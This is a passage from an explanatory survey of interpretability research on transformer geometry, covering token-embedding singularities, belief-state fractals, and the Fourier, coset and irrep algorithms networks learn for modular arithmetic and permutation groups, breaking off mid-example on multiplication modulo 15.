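They suggest that some irregularities arise because a token has several meanings. For example, "monitor" can be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" can become "launder", which applies to both clothes and money. This is plausible but hard to assess from examples, since many tokens that passed the test also have several meanings. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies but very different irregular tokens. Differences in training could explain this, but some tokens may also have failed the test by chance.

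### From embeddings to outputs

Robinson and colleagues argue that reading tokens in context cannot reliably remove the irregularities. If the token set is not a manifold, they reason, the set of all token sequences cannot be a manifold at two successive context lengths, so at best every other length avoids the problem.

The lemma behind this fails for some unusual spaces. In 1959 the mathematician R. H. Bing described one that is not a manifold, although its product with a line is. But the conclusion still holds if the dimension varies from token to token. In the example of the pole and the sheet, a pair of tokens has two dimensions if both are on the pole, three if only one is, and four if neither is. The dimension varies even more for longer sequences.

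Their other theorem concerns the model's output. Suppose that the tokens lie within some manifold of dimension d, that embeddings have ℓ entries, and that the context window holds w tokens. If we collect m output tokens, with

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w

then for almost all transformers, in a technical sense, the space of outputs contains a continuous copy of the space of inputs, including its singularities. For Mistral, ℓ and w are both 4,096. Using the median dimension of 48, m must be greater than 96, so 97 output tokens are enough. With the estimates at smaller radii, Mistral and Pythia meet the condition, while GPT-2 and Llemma do not. All four meet it with the estimates at larger radii. The median is a generous choice, because the surrounding manifold has to contain every token.

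Robinson and colleagues conclude that prompts with irregular tokens are likely to produce unstable answers. The theorem doesn't establish this, because a continuous copy sends sufficiently similar inputs to similar outputs whether or not the input space has singularities. They also did not compare how much a model's answers vary across equivalent prompts with and without irregular tokens, which is needed to test the claim. Their experiments also don't cover activations in later layers, where most of the computation takes place.

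### Stratified spaces

If embeddings don't form a manifold, the natural alternative is a stratified space, which consists of manifolds of different dimensions joined together, like the sheet with its pole. (Multiplication modulo a composite number has an algebraic version, since numbers that share a factor with the modulus form their own layers.) In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) had already described the embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral as stratified spaces whose pieces have negative curvature.

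*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (Curry, Lagasse and colleagues, 2025) applied the same counting method to a small transformer that plays a game in which the player collects two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. Across about 4,500 game images, most local dimensions were between 6 and 10, but some reached 21, typically when there were many spotlights. This makes sense because each spotlight adds a position to track. In four of the eight growth curves plotted, the slope fell and then rose again, which is inconsistent with a fiber bundle.

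Curry and colleagues also prove that a stratified space can produce almost any growth curve made of straight pieces with whole-number slopes. This helps explain the curves that manifolds can't produce, but it also makes the stratified hypothesis very hard to refute by counting neighbours, because nearly any result would fit.

Evidence from later layers is weaker. Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, sorted the last-layer embeddings of 3,000 texts into five groups and found that the groups differed in dimension, from 2 to 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. But they fixed the number of groups in advance, and a method that always returns five groups would probably find some differences in dimension even on a single curved surface.

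Other researchers have kept the manifold assumption in a weaker form. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites the work on token embeddings and assumes only that a smooth manifold approximates the data within each small neighbourhood. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's hidden states as a manifold but allows that smoothness may fail where the model's behaviour changes abruptly. Such an approximation can be useful even if it is false at a few points, as long as nobody relies on it near those points.

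### A fractal of belief states

Some activations form a pattern that is neither a manifold nor a small set of separate values. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found one in small transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step.

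Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 90% or moves to each of the others with probability 5%. It then emits the token associated with the new state with probability 85%, or each of the others with probability 7.5%.

The transformer sees only the tokens. To predict the next one as well as possible, a predictor needs the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, known as the belief state. Each new token x changes the belief according to Bayes' rule:

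new belief = η·T(x) / (sum of the entries of η·T(x))

η is the old belief, written as a row of three probabilities. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. If all three states start equally likely, seeing an A gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A changes it to about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), while a B after the first A changes it to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

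Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself near one corner. Further tokens produce copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal. However far one zooms in, it does not come to look like a line or a plane. Beliefs can also be arbitrarily close together, and similar beliefs give similar predictions, so it would be misleading to treat them as unrelated symbols. (In the experiment, contexts had at most ten tokens, which allows 88,572 sequences, so the recorded points only approximate the fractal.)

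Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on these sequences and recorded its final residual stream, a vector a with 64 entries. They then used linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c such that

b ≈ W·a + c

where b is the correct belief state. The result closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or 0.0003 after the network's final normalisation step. A typical error is therefore about 0.02 or less. The fit was similar on held-out data when they used only 20% of the examples for the regression. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce the fractal from arbitrary activations.

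The regression succeeds because it only has to recover coordinates in the flat triangle, regardless of which parts of the triangle are occupied. A linear method can therefore work well on a set that violates the manifold assumption, as long as the network stores the relevant coordinates linearly. By contrast, the slopes from counting neighbours in a fractal may not be whole numbers and may keep changing with the radius.

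However, a good fit on Mess3 doesn't show that the network represents beliefs about hidden states. In Mess3, the belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other through a linear formula, so a network that stored only the next-token probabilities would give an equally good fit.

Shai and colleagues addressed this with a process that emits two random bits followed by their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The final layer did not represent these beliefs well, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This is good evidence that the network keeps information about the more distant future.

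### How transformers compute beliefs

Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, and the effect of each token depends on the belief so far. Attention instead processes all earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer handles this difference on Mess3. Attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, and the corrections shrink by a constant factor with each step of distance (0.55 in one network). The result is also a fractal, but its shape differs from that of the correct beliefs. The MLP then approximately corrects the shape.

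The belief triangle gains dimensions quickly when several processes run at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. Each process has three latent dimensions, so a joint belief over all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in activations, and the subspaces for different processes were nearly perpendicular. When random noise in the tokens made the separate description inaccurate, the network still compressed to about ten dimensions early in training. With enough noise, it later used more dimensions.

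Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to two processes that respond to each other's outputs. Linear regression recovered the belief about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. When they replaced one of the two beliefs with its value from a different sequence, the model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the expected result. This is stronger evidence than regression alone because it shows that later computation uses the beliefs. The intervention did not work for every process they tried.

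### Belief states in language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained on ordinary text also form belief states. The researchers gave six open models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, with no further training. After about 15,000 letters, linear regression recovered the correct beliefs with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99.

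These values partly reflect how much information about recent tokens a large activation vector contains. Even when the researchers drew the letters independently, with no hidden process to track, regression recovered beliefs computed from recent letters surprisingly well for three of the four families of processes. For two families, though, the activations predicted beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did.

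Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with ones that the regression associated with a different sequence of beliefs. The models' predictions shifted to match the new beliefs, but inserting random beliefs had no such effect. Since the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, the shift might come only from the part of the representation that encodes those probabilities.

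In natural text, the hidden states are unknown, so there are no correct beliefs to use in a regression. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead searches for groups of SAE features whose combined activations form a simplex, the shape that beliefs over several states would have. But features can also span a simplex if each one covers a different range of a single variable, as Claude's ten features do for the character count. In that case, the best single feature should predict as well as the position within the simplex does, so comparing the two helps to distinguish a belief state from a single variable divided among features.

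## Finite groups: modular addition and permutations

Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle and use it in weekday arithmetic. Researchers can more easily work out how a circle could support arithmetic by studying a small transformer trained only on addition modulo a fixed number, because they can test every possible input and inspect all the weights. They can then do the same for groups that have no natural circle, such as the permutations of five objects.

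### Adding modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The input is a, b and an equals sign, where the network gives its answer. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

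Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by adding angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few values of k.
2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
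sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, so the right answer gets the largest logit.

The third step is linear, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights. The second step is harder because it requires multiplying terms that depend on a by terms that depend on b. Attention can compute such products, since it multiplies values by attention weights and both depend on the input. An MLP can compute them too. If a neuron squared its input u + v, for example, the result u² + 2uv + v² would contain the product uv. ReLU is a different nonlinearity, but a sum over many ReLU neurons can approximate the required products.

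The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. The network relied on five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits had almost exactly ten active directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. A weighted sum of the five waves cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Deleting any one of these frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, and deleting everything else lowered it by 70%, so the remainder was mostly noise. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

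Nanda and colleagues also tracked the network through training by measuring how well it would perform with only the five frequencies, and how well without them. The wave mechanism grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy on those pairs then jumped as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed what the network had memorised.

The algorithm isn't specific to transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time. By intervening on the weights, the paper also finds that the network's accuracy depends on the frequencies.

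### One circle or several

Why would a network use five frequencies when one already gives the right answer the highest score? Addition modulo 7 is small enough to work out in full. In the earlier example, four days after Saturday is 5 + 4 = 2 (modulo 7). The table shows each wave's score for each possible answer, arranged by how many days that answer is from the right one.

| Days from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
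|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, Wednesday scores only 0.377 higher than Tuesday and Thursday, so a little noise could reverse their order. The other frequencies arrange the same seven numbers around the circle in different orders. With k = 2, for instance, the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so different wrong answers score close to the right one. When we add all three waves, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

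The embeddings lose their order in the same way. With three circles, each number is a point in six dimensions, and any two of the seven points are √7, or about 2.65, apart, so they form a regular simplex. Wednesday is as far from Tuesday as it is from Sunday. The distances no longer reflect the order of the days, although the days are still evenly spaced around each circle.

The network that adds modulo 113 is in between, since it uses 5 of 56 possible frequencies. With a single frequency, the right answer would outscore the highest-scoring wrong answer by only about 0.0015. With the network's five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next whole number scores about −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answer is 16 away and scores about 2.59. So some wrong answers score closer to the right answer than others, but this has little to do with how close they are on the number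 line.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, questioned whether networks always add angles in this way. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every position the same fixed attention weight, so its attention layer could add information from a and b but not multiply it. Both typically learned circular embeddings and could reach perfect accuracy.

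Zhong and colleagues call the method of adding angles the clock. They argued that the network with fixed attention uses another method, the pizza, which starts from the midpoint between a and b on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. The midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, because the first factor can be negative. Absolute values remove this ambiguity, and ReLU neurons can compute them easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network can then double the angle using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The two methods produce different logits:

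clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm weak when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and all the logits are small. Modulo 7, for example, the factor for 0 + 3 is only 0.22 with k = 1 but 0.90 with k = 2, so a network can compensate by using several circles. In the network with fixed attention, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy, while three gave 91.4%.

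This weakness also provides a way to test for the pizza algorithm. In the network with fixed attention, the logit of the right answer depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. The network with ordinary attention did not show this dependence on a − b. They then trained networks with mixtures of the two kinds of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, with wider networks switching at a higher share.

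The dispute over these two methods concerns a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Their criterion for circular embeddings was met by 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task and at most 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion is strict, so some of the other networks may have embeddings that form imperfect circles. But some had embeddings along a line or a twisted three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Saurez and colleagues also found that their networks could divide modulo 97 without a circle in their embeddings.

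### Counting holes in a cloud of points

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are not separate algorithms. They group a network's neurons by frequency and study each group as one object. For each of the 3,481 input pairs modulo 59, they record the value of every neuron in a group just before the ReLU. Each pair gives one point, and they examine the shape of the cloud these points form.

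They assume that each neuron's input has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are phases that the neuron learned. From this they prove that the cloud is a flat disc if φ and ψ are equal in every neuron. If the phases are independent, it is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is exactly the set of midpoints that the pizza uses. Under this assumption the clock's circle of summed angles can't appear at this stage, so the result depends on how well the assumption fits real networks. It fits well in the first layer of all the architectures they studied.

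To compare shapes across many networks, they used persistent homology, a method for counting holes in a cloud of points. A finite set of points has no holes by itself, so the method connects all pairs of points closer than some distance r. It then fills in every triangle whose three corners are connected, and does the same in higher dimensions. As r grows, holes open and later close. Holes that stay open over a wide range of r probably reflect the shape of the whole cloud, and short-lived ones are probably noise.

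Mathematicians summarise the result in Betti numbers, which count separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities, in that order. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1).

If we place the seven weekdays on a single circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.87 apart, so a loop appears at r = 0.87. It lasts until r = 1.95, when every point is connected to every other. If we use all three frequencies together, every pair is 2.65 apart, so all the connections appear at once and no loop forms. Persistent homology therefore finds the circles only if we first separate the frequencies, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do by grouping the neurons.

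They applied it to 100 training runs of each design, at depths of one to three layers. In the first layer, the transformers with ordinary attention, those with fixed attention, and an MLP that adds the two embeddings mostly produced discs. In later layers and in the logits, these networks produced circles or discs. By contrast, an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side produced a torus and then a circle.

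They also compared the distributions of learned phases across 703 networks of each design, using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distributions for the two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.21 from that of the MLP that receives the embeddings side by side.

The most convincing evidence comes from two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of each algorithm. The clock network's first-layer cloud was also a disc, with over 99% of its variance in two dimensions. The Betti numbers are weaker evidence, because a line segment or a shapeless blob has the same Betti numbers as a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked some of the discs in the logits by hand and found that they were rings whose holes were too small for the method to detect.

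The two transformers still differ somewhat. With ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons already contain a term in a + b, as the clock requires. Zhong and colleagues' measures also still separate the two kinds on average, though not in every case. It therefore seems best to think of a range from equal phases and a disc to independent phases and a torus. Both transformers are nearer the disc, and the one with fixed attention is slightly closer to it.

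### Approximate remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a description meant to cover both methods. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

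Each remainder corresponds to a coset. A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same operation, and a coset is the set formed by combining every element of a subgroup with some fixed element. Modulo 6, the numbers {0, 3} form a subgroup, with cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A network could in principle add modulo 91 by finding the answer's coset modulo 7 and its coset modulo 13. But 59 and 113 are prime, so addition modulo either has no useful subgroups.

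McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate cosets instead. Modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 gives the same output for numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, so it responds to exact cosets. Modulo 67, a neuron with the same frequency responds to numbers that are close together on its circle, and its response falls off gradually. Each frequency narrows the answer down to such a set, and the sum over several frequencies picks out one number.

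They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their bound implies that with four random frequencies, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer leads every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. Four is close to the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. In transformers and MLPs trained on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

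The networks trained on addition modulo 66 tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. However, they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that don't correspond to exact cosets, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. This is some evidence that exact cosets have no special role in modular addition.

The description is consistent with nearly everything researchers have found in circular networks, partly because any network whose neurons follow waves at several frequencies would probably fit it, whether it resembled the clock or the pizza algorithm. The prediction about the number of frequencies is more informative, but it fails for MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use all the available frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding an embedding or a second layer reduces the number to a handful.

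### Permutations, irreps and characters

The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S₅, in which two permutations are combined by applying one after the other. The order matters. For example, swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different result from doing the same swaps in the opposite order. The networks in this line of work receive two permutations x and y and must output their product xy. They are MLPs with one hidden layer and separate embeddings for the two inputs. Each symbol always stands for the same permutation, so a network can store facts about that permutation in the embedding. This fails if the symbols change meaning from one sequence to the next.

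Permutations don't fit on a circle, but they do correspond to matrices. A matrix representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements:

ρ(x)·ρ(y) = ρ(xy)

The rotations of the heptagon are a matrix representation of addition modulo 7, and the five-by-five matrices that reorder the entries of a vector are one for S₅. These five-by-five matrices leave any vector with five equal entries unchanged, so we can split that direction off. The remaining four dimensions can't be split further. A matrix representation that can't be split is an irrep, and this four-dimensional one is called the standard irrep of S₅. S₅ also has a one-dimensional sign irrep, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

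The character of a group element is the trace of its matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. For the five-by-five matrices, the trace is the number of objects that stay in place. The standard irrep's character is one less, so it is 4 for the identity, 2 for a single swap, 1 for a rotation of three objects, and 0 or −1 for the rest. Characters are useful here because they are always largest at the identity.

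### Three accounts of the same networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used these ideas to extend the Fourier algorithm to any finite group. In their account, the embeddings hold the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), the hidden layer multiplies them, and the output weights score each possible answer z by

score(z) = tr ρ(xyz⁻¹)

where tr stands for the trace. If z is the right answer, xyz⁻¹ is the identity and the score is as large as possible. This relies on every z having an inverse, so operations without inverses need some other account. For rotations of a circle, the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), and the whole procedure reduces to the Fourier algorithm. Each frequency is an irrep.

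In their main network, the logits matched only the characters of the standard and sign irreps, which together explained 84.8% of the variance. When the researchers replaced the logits with this approximation, the loss fell by 70%. The sign irrep lowers the scores of answers that are wrong by one swap, which are the closest competitors under the standard irrep. If the two irreps have equal weight, the right answer scores 4 + 1 = 5, an answer that is wrong by one swap scores 2 − 1 = 1, and one that is wrong by a rotation of three objects scores 1 + 1 = 2. Other networks used other irreps, which varied with the random initialization. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share a family of algorithms, but that researchers can't infer one network's details from another's.

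In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, and that these values matched the cosets of some subgroup. For example, the permutations that keep object 1 in place form a subgroup, and those that move it to position 5 form one of that subgroup's cosets.

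A neuron could test whether xy belongs to this coset by comparing two positions. If y acts first, object 1 ends up in position 5 only if y puts it in the position whose contents x then moves to position 5. The neuron can assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions, then subtract the value of the position from which x fills position 5 from the value of the position where y puts object 1. The result is zero exactly when the two positions match.

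The ReLU sets negative results to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, object 1 is not in position 5, and the output weights give higher logits to permutations that put it elsewhere. The 25 combinations of object and position together identify every permutation. Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks test coset membership rather than multiply matrices.

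In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the networks learn a finite set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute, a structure both accounts had missed. For the standard irrep of S₅, the set has five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and each permutation moves every vector exactly onto one of the five. In a network trained on permutations of four objects, the vectors extracted from the weights were the corners of a tetrahedron.

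Let B be this set, and let a be another vector that stays fixed. Wu and colleagues found that the networks add up circuits of the form

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors b and b′ in B, and each pair has its own neuron or small set of neurons. The ReLU contains what the neuron receives from x and y, and the factor in front is its output weight for z. Since the matrices only permute B, one can relabel the vectors and rewrite the sum as

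f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU(aᵀb − aᵀb′)

The score now depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z is the right answer.

An example shows why the right answer wins. Suppose that the products aᵀb for the five vectors are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, as in the coset neuron above. With the standard irrep at its usual scale, the formula simplifies to

score = 8 − (total of all increases)

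where x⁻¹zy⁻¹ rearranges the five values and we add up how much each value rises. For the right answer nothing moves, so the score is 8. If the rearrangement swaps 4 and 2, one value rises by 2 and the score is 6. If it swaps 4 and −4, the score is 0. Every wrong answer makes at least one value rise, so the right answer always has the highest score. Its lead is also the same for every pair of inputs.

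The formula accounts for both earlier findings. The term bᵀρ(x)a is a weighted sum of the entries of an irrep's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, because it depends only on which vector x moves onto b. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input has both properties exactly when it has this form.

They also explain why, as the earlier work found, networks learn the other four-dimensional irrep of S₅, which is the standard one multiplied by the sign, much less often. The smallest set of vectors that this irrep permutes has ten members, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard irrep.

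### Testing an explanation with a proof

Causal interventions had not settled whether the coset account was correct. Stander and colleagues ran a series of them, and the results were consistent with the account. But Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the interventions on a network for which the account could not be right.

They therefore used a different test, called a compact proof. The idea is that if we understand a network, we should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. They wrote a program that does the following:

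1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

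A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but never make it false, because the third step measures the real network. At worst, the program guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%, which is true of any network. The program is faster than brute force because the second step needs only one input, since the lead is the same for all inputs, and the third step avoids computing every logit for every pair. Its running time grows with the square of the group's size instead of the cube.

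Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and used their explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The program that computed these guarantees took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all 14,400 input pairs. The time saved is too small to be useful in itself and matters only as a sign of understanding how the networks work.

Wu and colleagues obtained no useful guarantee of accuracy from either earlier account alone. A program based on the coset account gave a lower bound of 0% for every network, and the irrep account does not specify how the hidden layer multiplies matrices.

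This seems to settle the dispute for the networks with strong guarantees. These networks use irreps and their neurons respond to cosets, but neither fact alone explains how the neurons combine to give the right answer. The permuted vectors explain this well enough to predict the network's accuracy on inputs the program never runs.

The other networks are less well understood. Many received an accuracy guarantee of 0%, although brute force showed that they were almost perfectly accurate. In 45 of the 100 networks, Wu and colleagues found a departure from the formula: either the vector a differed between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. The same networks had passed the earlier checks for irreps and cosets, so those checks can miss such departures.

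However, a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the guarantee also depends on how researchers turn the explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the coset account may have been too pessimistic.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any finite group use exact or approximate cosets. That could well be true of individual neurons, but the S₅ results suggest that it would still leave out much of what one needs to explain the network's answers.

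### Why training finds irreps

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that training produces irreps in a simplified setting. Their proof covers any finite group and a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron has separate weights for each of the two inputs and for the output. With probability 1 over the random initialization, training drives each neuron to use a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different).

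The theorem also states that the three sets of weights come to match each other, and that each takes an especially simple form. A neuron ends up with something like bᵀρ(x)a, for two vectors a and b, rather than an arbitrary mixture of the entries of ρ(x). Wu and colleagues found this form in their networks. But the theorem doesn't state that b belongs to a finite set that the group permutes, so it doesn't explain the cosets.

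For commutative groups such as modular addition, He and colleagues also prove that each neuron settles on the irrep that had an advantage at the random start, and that with enough neurons all the irreps appear about equally often. The logits then approach a pattern in which the right answer is 2 units above the background, while a + a and b + b are each 1 unit above it. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, would be 2 units above the background, and the wrong answers 3 and 1 would each be 1 unit above it, because 5 + 5 = 3 and 4 + 4 = 1. All other answers would be level, much as in the sum over three frequencies.

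The proof makes several assumptions that the experiments above don't satisfy:

- The neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which both choices led to similar features.
- The network trains on the full table of products, so the theorem can't explain how networks come to answer pairs they have never seen.
- Training moves continuously instead of in discrete steps. It first adjusts only the direction of each neuron's weights, and their overall scale comes later.
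- The logits start out very small, which allows He and colleagues to replace the usual loss with a simpler one.

The last assumption may be the most important. The theorem describes where training ends up under the simpler loss, but He and colleagues show that the two losses lead to similar weights only for a limited time. That time is longer when the initial logits are smaller. The network in the theorem also has no attention layer, so the proof doesn't cover the transformer that adds modulo 113.

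## Arithmetic without inverses, and ordinary integers

The group algorithm scores each candidate answer using that candidate's inverse. In multiplication modulo a composite number, some candidates have no inverse, so a network that learns this task must use a different method for at least those candidates. Multiplication modulo a prime doesn't have this problem, although researchers took some time to see that the group algorithm applies there.

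### Multiplication modulo a prime

Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 has an inverse, so these six numbers form a group under multiplication. Each of them is also a power of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply two numbers, we can add their exponents modulo 6. For example, 4 has exponent 4 and 5 has exponent 5. The sum is 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3 is the exponent of 6, so the answer is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 4·5 = 20, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. Mathematicians call the exponent a discrete logarithm.

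*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication used all Fourier frequencies about equally, while those trained on addition used only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to earlier researchers looking for waves along the numbers in their usual order, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If we instead sort the numbers by their discrete logarithms, the embeddings of a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 contain only a few frequencies, and its neurons group by frequency. The network therefore multiplies by adding angles, as in modular addition.

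### Numbers without inverses

Modulo 6, the multiples of 2 are 0, 2 and 4. None of them is 1, so 2 has no multiplicative inverse. It is a zero-divisor, meaning that multiplying it by some nonzero number gives zero, as in 2·3 = 0. The numbers modulo 6 therefore don't form a group under multiplication. They form a monoid, which is a set with an associative operation and an identity element, but not necessarily inverses.

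Multiplying by a zero-divisor can also lose information. Modulo 15, both 4·3 and 14·3 equal 12, so no operation can recover the first factor from the answer. Since 12 has no inverse either, the group algorithm cannot score it.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, proposed an account that gets around this. It relies on a known result about square-free moduli, which are those that no prime divides twice. If we sort the numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus, each class is a group of its own. Modulo 6, the classes are:

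| Greatest common divisor with 6 | Numbers | Identity within the class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 5 | 1 | 5·5 = 1 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 4 | 2·4 = 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3·3 = 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0·0 = 0 |

Multiplying by 4 modulo 6 leaves both members of 4's class unchanged, so 4 is their local identity. Since 2·2 = 4, the number 2 is its own local inverse, even though it has no ordinary inverse modulo 6.

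Chen and colleagues suggest that a network first identifies the class of the product and then applies the group algorithm inside that class. For 4·3 modulo 15, this works as follows:

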